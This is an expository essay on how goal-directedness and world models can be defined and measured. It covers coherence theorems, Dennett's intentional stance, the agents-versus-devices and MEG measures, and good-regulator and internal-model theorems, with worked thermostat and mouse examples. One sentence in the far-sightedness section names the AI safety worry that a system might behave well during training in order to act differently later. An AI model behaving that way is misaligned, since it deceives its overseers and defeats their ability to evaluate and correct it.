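The system scores 1 at every step, and a system that acts differently at any step scores less. A faulty heater controller that switches on and off in alternate minutes, whatever the temperature, scores 10 out of 10 over ten minutes on its own function. Controller B, warming a room from 15 °C, keeps the heater on for six minutes and then off for four. It matches the faulty controller in five of the ten minutes, so it scores only 5 on the faulty controller's function, even though it gets the room to 20 °C and the faulty controller doesn't.

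The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common inference. According to theorems about rational choice, an agent should give consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total. Some people concluded from this that a very intelligent machine would have to pursue goals in the ordinary sense. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells it, Shah pointed out that even a creature that just twitches is maximising some utility function. The theorems therefore don't rule out a twitching machine.

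McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved a related result about systems that an observer sees only from the outside. They defined a goal by an event, called success, that may happen at each step, and the best policy as the one most likely to bring success about at least once. They showed that a policy is the single best one for some combination of goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. A random policy can't be the single best, because if tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, always taking the first must be just as good.

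This changes if the system has limited abilities. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. The driver will leave too early by always turning off and miss the exit by never doing so. Turning off at each exit with probability *p* succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is greatest when *p* is 1/2, so the single best policy is to toss a coin at each exit. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle of this kind to show that ideal behaviour depends on which policies one compares. They also doubt that an observer can tell agents from non-agents, even in principle, by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

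The idea of maximising utility becomes informative again only if we restrict the utility functions, for example by letting utility depend only on outcomes and not on the actions themselves. Suppose a device heats a perfectly insulated room from 18 to 20 °C, cools it back to 18 and starts again, burning fuel both ways. If utility depends only on the temperature and the fuel burned, and less fuel is better, no ranking of temperatures can justify this cycle in the long run, because the device could leave the room at the highest-ranked temperature in the cycle and burn no more fuel.

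This restriction is too strict for some goals. A chess player who wants to win without cheating cares about how the game is won as well as the final position. Other options are to allow only simple utility functions, or only those for which the system's choice of action makes a real difference to its expected utility. The theorems about rational choice do not require any of these restrictions. Evolution and machine training may still favour systems that fit them, since both tend to select for results and would eliminate a device that burns fuel going in circles. But that argument concerns how systems come to exist, and it needs separate evidence.

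Writers on AI safety commonly expect five things of a goal-directed system:

- Its goals come from a restricted set, so that not every utility function counts.
- Describing it by its goal helps people explain and predict what it does.
- It adapts when circumstances change.
- It takes long-term consequences into account.
- It pursues its goal efficiently, although it need not be very good at reaching it.

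Far-sightedness is the most controversial of the five properties, and the only one that directly requires foresight. Psychologists and philosophers who write about goal-directed behaviour usually don't require any particular time horizon, so they count a mouse that runs to the nearest cheese as goal-directed. AI safety researchers care about long horizons because some of the dangers they worry about depend on them. For example, a system might behave well during training in order to act differently later.

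### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known way of telling useful goal descriptions from empty ones. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behavior. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that the system works as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

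The intentional stance works well for people. Someone who knows that a friend wants to catch the 8:15 train can predict that the friend will be at the station by then, whether on foot or by taxi. A physicist would need an enormous amount of information to make the same prediction. Dennett thought that if the stance predicts a system's behavior well, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has beliefs and desires. Okasha explains that Dennett saw no sharp line between genuinely wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it, so on his view researchers should ask only whether the stance is useful. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, read him as roughly denying that there is any observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

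Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to a thermostat, but thought little ties a simple thermostat to temperature in particular, since the same device could regulate a car's speed if it were connected differently. As a system senses more of its surroundings and can act in more ways, fewer environments suit it, and it reacts when moved to one that doesn't. An observer then has much less freedom in describing what it wants. Some theorists assign beliefs to simple regulators in a similar way, which bears on whether successful control requires a model.

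The intentional stance applies to any system that behaves as a rational agent would, even one without foresight, because the observer does the reasoning about what such an agent would do. Dennett did not say how to measure whether one description is better than another, but others have tried to.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent tries to maximise a utility function. If both kinds are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

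P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the possible agents, and M_d is the same for devices.

They illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing program, for which they use AlphaGo's policy network. The network can play Go at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win" is very simple.

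In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it. A device responds only to what is in the square ahead and to its own last move. It can see six kinds of square and may have just made any of four moves, so its rule is a table with 24 entries. There are 4²⁴ such tables, more than 10¹⁴.

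Suppose the triangle has just moved right. It goes four more squares right and then four squares up, across open floor, to the red balloon. With their formulas, the agent hypothesis gives this path a probability of at least

1/4 × 1/9 × 1/16 = 1/576.

The 1/4 is the prior chance that the goal is the red balloon. The 1/9 comes from not knowing in advance how often the agent makes mistakes. The 1/16 covers the first four moves, when going up would have been just as good as going right. Under the device hypothesis, the path has a probability of only 1/11,200, largely because the triangle went right four times and then went up when facing the same kind of empty square. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 95%. A triangle that keeps circling along the walls is more likely a device, because a simple table predicts its turns and the pursuit of a balloon doesn't explain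 them.

The result depends on the observer. Someone who already knows a lot about mechanisms, or who has a faster computer, may find the device description easier to use. Orseau and colleagues also warn that if the calculation penalises devices for the time they take to compute but doesn't penalise agents for the time they take to plan, everything may look like an agent. They suggest correcting this bias by penalising agent descriptions more heavily for their length.

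### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The comparison with devices requires a list of possible devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal hypothesis with random choice instead. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better one predicts a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

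The measure must not assume that the system is perfect, because a clumsy mouse can still want cheese. For each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the real one. For a policy π and a utility function U,

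MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

π* ranges over the most random policies, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can respond to when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and E_π averages over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese on the left or the right. It sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Eating the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. There is only one decision with two options, so each π* amounts to a prediction that the mouse will go towards the cheese with some probability *q*. The score for a given *q* is

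0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q) − log(1/2).

It is highest when *q* is 0.8. With natural logarithms, the first two terms then add up to −0.50, and log(1/2) is −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is *q* = 1, and MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats. A mouse that chooses at random has an MEG of 0.

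These figures agree with the paper's definition, apart from a small error in the paper's notation. The definition labels each π* by its expected utility, but the paper labels the best one for the first mouse 0.8, which is its chance of getting the cheese. With utilities of +1 and −1, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The error doesn't affect the score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but add that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, so a mouse doesn't become more goal-directed because an observer values the cheese at 2 instead of 1.

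When the goal is unknown, the method searches a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. Shah's construction is a problem again here, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend on the system's own actions. To avoid this, the observer chooses in advance which features of the world the goal may concern, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese, and excludes the actions. The result then depends heavily on that choice, and the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out features that matter to the system's goal.

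They also tested the measure in a simulated grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When they enlarged the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because many more policies would have done well, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

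MEG is better understood as a measure of how strong the evidence for a desire is than of how strong the desire is, because it depends on how hard the goal is to reach. Two people who always get home may want equally to be there, but the one with the harder route gives more evidence of wanting it.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, its best score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its best score for goals about next week. They see this as an advantage, because researchers do not need to look far into the future to detect a goal. But it also means that the measure can't show that a system is looking far ahead. In the grid with the U-shaped wall, the planner chose its first steps because of where the whole route would end, but an observer can predict each move at least as well by saying that the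 planner prefers one particular square next. An animal with a cached value for every square would fit that description too.

### Reflexes, forecasts and how a policy arose

Neither the comparison with devices nor MEG can distinguish a reflex from a plan if both produce the same behaviour. For example, controllers B and C get the same score for the goal of keeping the original room at 20 °C, although only B predicts anything. B would score higher in tests with different lags and targets, unless C had a complete table of thresholds.

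Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask instead why a system has its policy. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. An online summary with the same title gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so its effect on the flow does not explain its size.

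Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. In a passage quoted in *discovering agents*, a forum discussion of the paper, the researchers imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by their definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy.

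The heater controllers show how this test differs from a test for foresight. Suppose the heater's lag changes from 4 minutes to 2.

| System | Switches off at, original lag | Switches off at, new lag | Adapts, as Kenton and colleagues require | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, measuring the lag itself | 18 °C | 19 °C | yes | yes |
| B, with the old lag stored | 18 °C | 18 °C | no | yes |
| C alone | 18 °C | 18 °C | no | no |
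| C and an installer who knows the new lag | 18 °C | 19 °C | yes | yes, in the installer's reasoning |

B with a stored lag makes a forecast every minute but does not adapt, so it fails the test. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass without forecasting anything, because it tried new settings when he reversed one of its connections. The test therefore picks out systems shaped by the effects of their own actions. This can happen through foresight, trial and error, or natural selection, which made lineages of *E. coli* stop preparing for maltose when none arrived.

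This distinction is still useful because it explains why people tend to attribute a simple thermostat's goal to its engineer but a learning animal's goal to the animal. It also explains why Mayr kept returning to natural selection, although he had said that a program's origin did not matter.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test requires someone to label certain variables in a causal model as "mechanisms", meaning variables that set how other variables behave. They show that the same mouse and cheese count as containing an agent if the model has these labels, but not if it lacks them. Their own measure needs no labels, but it describes only the situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that scoring a system after its environment has changed might combine the strengths of both approaches.

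### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Several of their examples modify the mouse scenario. In one, the corridor contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

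The formula handles these examples better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every action gives the same expected utility, π* can only be random choice, and MEG is 0. They accept this for the missing cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. That seems to misread a score of 0, which means that the behaviour provides no evidence of goal-directedness. The real difficulty is that a hungry mouse may search an empty maze for cheese all day, and MEG for getting cheese is still 0. The dried-up stream raised the same difficulty for the cybernetic view.

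This view is harder to answer when it concerns the precise content of a goal. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can add another condition to almost any goal without changing the predictions for the cases observed so far. Experiments can rule out many of these alternatives, for example by replacing the cheese with a yellow block, but no finite set rules out all of them.

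Other agents add a further complication, because the best move for each depends on what the others will do. If two mice are competing for one piece of cheese and one turns away, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

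David Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions that an agent should meet, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. But a person using a stick may count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- It is the source of its own actions. But whether an analysis finds such a source depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
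- It has a goal. But a reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts to what it senses. But one can say that a fixed policy adapts, because its output changes with its input, or that it does not, because the same input always produces the same output.

They call these choices together a reference frame and conclude that it makes no sense to ask how much agency a system has without specifying the frame.

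The argument shows that these choices are necessary, but not that they are arbitrary. A system consisting of controller C alone makes no forecast, but one that also includes the installer does. The answer changes because the two boundaries enclose different things, and observers who draw the same boundary should agree. Speed also depends on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. The comparison is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They suggest that predictive power might be a good basis for choosing between frames, which is close to Dennett's criterion.

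Okasha raises the more radical possibility that people project goals onto nature, and gives three reasons to take it seriously. First, biologists talk constantly about functions, but few of them, apart from neuroscientists and psychologists, use the term "goal-directed". Second, the processes that philosophers call goal-directed have little in common. Finding out how a salamander regrows a leg, for example, teaches us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychological experiments suggest that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Tadpoles, fireflies and immune systems may be grouped together only because they all remind people of someone trying to do something.

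Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA shows how strong this inclination can be. In the 1960s, people became emotionally attached to it, although it did little more than pick out keywords and turn their own statements into questions. We can check such a projection by testing the predictions it leads to. Anyone who expected ELIZA to act as a caring listener would soon have made bad predictions, while someone who knew its rules would have made good ones. A feeling that something has a goal is therefore not enough for the intentional stance.

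Dennett answered the charge of projection by arguing that the patterns people pick out from the intentional stance are real. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, including the exact sounds a stockbroker was about to make. But unless they also thought in terms of wants and beliefs, they would miss that many other sounds, or a written note, would have placed the same order. This is a fact about the stockbroker, and it was true before anyone noticed it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description that is shorter than a full list of the details and still predicts well. Two observers may use different patterns and both predict well, but an observer who says that AlphaGo's policy network is trying to lose will mispredict most of its games.

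This is a good answer to the claim that goals exist only in the observer's description. But it treats a goal as a real pattern in behaviour, and such a pattern can arise with or without foresight. Okasha accepts that Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real from apparent wanting, but he thinks some cases are clear. The *Portia* spider's detours look planned, and an observer who assumes a plan will often predict them correctly. Once the observer knows that the spider steers by horizontal lines, describing it in terms of beliefs and desires makes its behaviour harder to understand.

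## Whether successful control requires a model

According to the title of a famous theorem in cybernetics, anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Yet the *Portia* spider reaches its prey without a plan, and controller A keeps a room near 20 °C without a forecast. Both seem to manage with a built-in preference and some feedback. If the title is right, controller A had a model all along, and preferring an outcome can't be distinguished from modelling the world.

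Later writers have repaired the theorem, replaced it, or proved something quite different under the same slogan. Their results differ mainly in what counts as a model, and under one of the definitions a doorstop has one.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that making a model is necessary for regulation rather than optional. They thought this would give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain regulates its owner's survival and so would have to model its surroundings.

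In their setup, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together fix an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the bird's path and the wind vary, and the hunter's aim has to vary with them if every shot is to hit. Regulation is successful, by their definition, when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

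"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes follows a fixed rule, with one action for each state of the system. If a regulator takes different actions in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. Alternating between actions that lead to the same outcome doesn't change the entropy, but it makes the regulator more complex than it needs to be.

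For example, suppose days are cold or mild equally often. Full heat on a cold day and half heat on a mild day both bring a room to 20 °C, while full heat on a mild day brings it to 24 °C. A regulator that always uses full heat on cold days and half heat on mild days gets 20 °C every day, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it instead tosses a coin on mild days to choose between full and half heat, the room reaches 24 °C on a quarter of all days, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

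Conant and Ashby call this kind of rule a model because the regulator's actions reflect the system's states. But the rule is only a table of responses, like controller C's threshold, and nobody could use it to predict what half heat would do on a cold day. If full heat happened to give 20 °C in any weather, the rule "always full" would be optimal and would count as a model of the weather, even though it doesn't distinguish between one state and another.

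The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

The mathematician John Baez, quoted in the discussion of John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), got stuck on the original paper on the theorem because it doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Wentworth, quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper's claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables and structure from information about them.

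Entropy is also an odd measure of success. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets rubbish every day, so its outcome has the lowest entropy. Others replied that "good" here only means keeping things regular, and that one can define the outcome so that lowering its entropy amounts to raising expected utility. That seems to answer the objection, but it doesn't make a table of responses a model.

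In Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem, the regulator has to store information from data about a system before it learns its task. If the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in the system would change the best response to some task, the regulator has to store everything the data reveal about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption by letting chance affect the outcome. Wentworth's change matters more to the question about goals, because a fixed response can be enough for one goal but not for many.

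Conant and Ashby also argued for acting early, independently of their theorem. A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if someone blows ice-cold air over the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation, since each error has to occur before it can respond. This is a good reason to anticipate in the broad sense, but a reflex that links cold skin to extra heat is enough for that.

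### Copying the disturbance

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It originally concerned linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. If a controller has to completely remove the error from a certain class of disturbances, even when the machine it controls differs slightly from its specification, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. As Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the copy is an integrator for constant disturbances and an oscillator for ones that rise and fall in a regular wave.

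An integrator is a running total. The simple cruise control had none, so it always left the car slightly slow. Suppose the controller in the same car (10 mph per degree of throttle, minus 5 mph per 1% of slope) instead adds 0.05 degrees to the throttle every second for each mile per hour below the set speed. The car is travelling at 65 mph on a flat road when it reaches a 1% hill.

| Seconds on the hill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | In the long run |
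|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle (degrees) | 6.5 | 6.75 | 6.875 | 6.94 | 7 |
| Speed (mph) | 60 | 62.5 | 63.75 | 64.4 | 65 |

Once the shortfall is gone, the running total stays constant, as the slope does. In this sense the controller contains a copy of a constant slope. If the road steepens by 0.1 percentage points every second, the car settles at 1 mph too slow, because the controller's copy doesn't steepen with it. Removing this error would take a second running total.

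Like the link between lactose and maltose in *E. coli*, the copy represents what the world does regardless of what the controller does. Ruffini notes that the engineer must know enough about the machine to keep it stable, but that the principle requires a copy of only the disturbance. A world model has to predict the results of actions, so even a perfect regulator of this kind need not contain one.

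Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham that also covers nonlinear systems. It rests on four assumptions:

- The environment runs by itself and disturbs the plant, which is the thing under control. The controller can observe the plant's state but cannot affect the environment.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
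- Once it is there, the controller runs by itself and no longer responds to the plant.
- Once it is there, the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else.

The controller's states therefore change in step with the environment's. Translating the environment's state into a controller state and then moving forward one step gives the same result as moving forward first and then translating. Because several environment states may correspond to one controller state, even a controller with only one state counts as a trivial model of any environment.

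Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to motivate and the one before it quite strong. In ordinary heating, for example, people open doors and the wind changes, so a thermostat has to keep reading its thermometer even when the room is at the right temperature. The abstract version therefore doesn't cover Controller A. The original version doesn't either, because, as Ruffini points out, a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator and swings around its setting without ever holding it exactly.

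### Beliefs that an observer assigns

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids these assumptions by letting an observer supply the model. The observer chooses a good set, which contains every combination of controller and environment states that counts as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. A controller is a good regulator if such a set exists, so it needs to succeed from only some starting points.

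The observer then assigns beliefs. When the controller is in state *x*, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that go with *x* in the regulating set *R*:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

According to the theorem, these beliefs always change as would those of a reasoner who knows how the environment works, what the controller has just done and what its sensor reads. The reasoner may forget details but never rule out a state that is still possible. The beliefs also always imply that the controller is meeting its goal.

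A thermostat makes this less mysterious. Suppose the room warms by 1 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by 1 °C a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set is any temperature from 19 to 21 °C. The system then goes round four combinations:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19.

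In the four states that make up the regulating set, the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off, so this is what the thermostat "believes" in each case. A reasoner who starts with the first belief expects 20 or 21 °C after another minute of heating. If the thermometer then reads 21 °C, the thermostat switches the heater off and its assigned belief becomes "20 or 21", which is true but less precise than the thermometer reading.

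The observer does all the reasoning here. The thermostat has two internal states, and the fact that heating adds a degree a minute comes from the observer's description of the room. Virgo and colleagues accept this and present their approach as related to Dennett's intentional stance. Different observers can assign different beliefs to the same device, but only some assignments fit its behavior.

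Their extreme case is a doorstop. It has only one state, so they always assign it the same belief, that the door is in an acceptable position and will remain in one. This satisfies the theorem, but they call the model trivial and doubt that it should be taken seriously. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. A thermostat with two possible beliefs is much closer to the doorstop. They also don't conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that anyone who designs a regulator must begin by building a model.

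Ruffini offers another general result, based on how far a regulator simplifies what happens. With a thermostat working, a short computer program could reproduce the record of room temperatures. With it off, the record follows the weather and needs a longer program. Let Δ be the difference between the lengths of the two shortest programs, in bits. Let *M* be the number of bits that a description of the regulator saves when one describes the world. Given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is then at most

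C × 2^(M − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. With Δ = 30 and M = 10, the second factor is about one in a million. Regulators that greatly simplify their world are therefore likely to share information with it, if one starts from the assumption that shorter programs are more probable.

By this standard, a thermostat contains a little information about the world, since its rule reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature. But the shared information may be far too little to predict the results of an action. Its presence is also only probable. For example, a heater that has jammed on can hold a thermometer at the top of its scale. This produces a very simple record, though the heater shares almost no information with the weather outside.

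### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves a result much closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Its theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals, and the model recovered from such an agent gives the probability of each result of each action.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be to reach a state at the next step, to reach it eventually, or to achieve several sub-goals in order. A goal may also offer a choice, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot has to either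 repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

Two numbers describe how good the agent is. The goal depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in a sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy, so its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that policy's. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

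An investigator can recover a probability by giving the agent either-or goals and looking at its first move. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability *P*, and the investigator wants to find *P* from the robot's policy alone. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most *k* times, or it can turn right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than *k* times. The first turn commits the robot to one option.

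If *P* is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best policy therefore turns right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for *P*. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option at each step has less than 90% of the better option's chance. The investigator doesn't need to see the robot press the button or look inside the robot.

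Ten presses make a goal of depth 21: the first turn, and then a press and a result each time. In general, the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives

- n = 51: √(0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.105
- n = 201: √(0.5 / 180) ≈ 0.053.

Even a poor agent has to carry accurate information if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the error bound falls to 0.053 at n = 1,801. But for a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.010 at δ = 0.1 and n = 201, which is as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not have learned about some unlikely transitions.

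Depth is the number of sub-goals, not the time needed to reach them. "Eventually reach the food" has a depth of 1, however long the way round the wall, and so does a salmon's goal of reaching its home stream. At this depth (n = 1), the formula divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. An animal can therefore pursue one distant goal for months without the theorem implying that it has a world model.

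Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. For goals with a depth of up to 50 by their measure, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still worked well on average.

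However, each of these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from behaviour when the agent already has one. It does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one. Raising the limit from 50 to 600 barely reduced the errors, to 0.155 and 0.031, probably because the remaining error came from mistakes in the agents' own models. The paper explains that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the same queries return that mistaken model.

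Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that has to cope with changed surroundings needs to know still more. Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp and a fan together. An agent can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the reverse. It needs to know this only if someone may disconnect one of them. Controller B has a similar need when a new radiator changes the lag.

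### Goals that end after one step

The same paper's second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that knowing even a perfect policy for such goals does not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability, so an estimate might be wrong by as much as 1. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices give no evidence about them.

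Such a policy can still reveal which action is better. Suppose an optimal agent has to light a lamp at the next step and presses the left of two switches. The left switch must then be at least as likely to work as the right. Their respective probabilities of working could be 90% and 20%, 3% and 1%, or equal, but not 20% and 90%. The paper's statement that no procedure can "even partially determine" the probabilities is therefore right about each probability on its own, but a little too strong about the two together.

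With only an order of this kind, the agent can press the better switch every time without knowing how often either works, just as an animal can act on a cached value without predicting a particular outcome. This is probably the clearest mathematical support for the idea that preference can succeed without a world model. It doesn't show that short-sighted agents lack models, since an agent with a perfect model might press the same switch.

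### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about deeper goals assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses at random can hide some of what it has learned. If it tosses a coin between the two options of an either-or goal, it achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about what it has learned. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half and looks for the value of *k* at which the more likely choice changes. The estimates are less precise than for an agent that never randomises. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error bound is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

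For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes also found simpler queries. Each original goal includes a huge number of sequences, since the door may open seven times out of ten in many different orders. The new queries compare just two sequences, such as one success and three failures in a row. If an optimal agent chooses the single success, then P ≥ (1 − P)³, so *P* is at least about 0.32. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem as the goals get deeper.

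The result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually press the button the required number of times, perhaps without ever detecting that it has achieved the goal. It needs skill only for the first move, when it has to pick the more likely option. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such a world would not need the probabilities at all.

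This example shows that the theorem implies little about how an agent works. The agent has to contain the right answers about the door, but it doesn't use them after its first move.

### Recovered, stored or consulted

A claim that a controller "has a model" can mean that someone could recover a model from its behaviour, that it stores one, or that it consults one when it acts. Suppose three travellers catch the same trains. The first has no map, only a list of the next train to catch for every pair of stations, but anyone could work out much of the railway map from that list. The second has a map in a coat pocket but follows the crowd. Only the third plans, by comparing routes on a map.

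| Result | Can someone recover a model? | Does the controller store it? | Does it consult it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Only a rule from states to actions | Not shown | Not shown |
| Internal model principle | Yes, of the disturbances, under strong assumptions | Yes, in that its states change in step with them | The copy drives the output, but not by comparing actions |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer who already knows the environment can assign one | Not shown | Not shown |
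| Ruffini | Probably some shared information | Not shown | Not shown |
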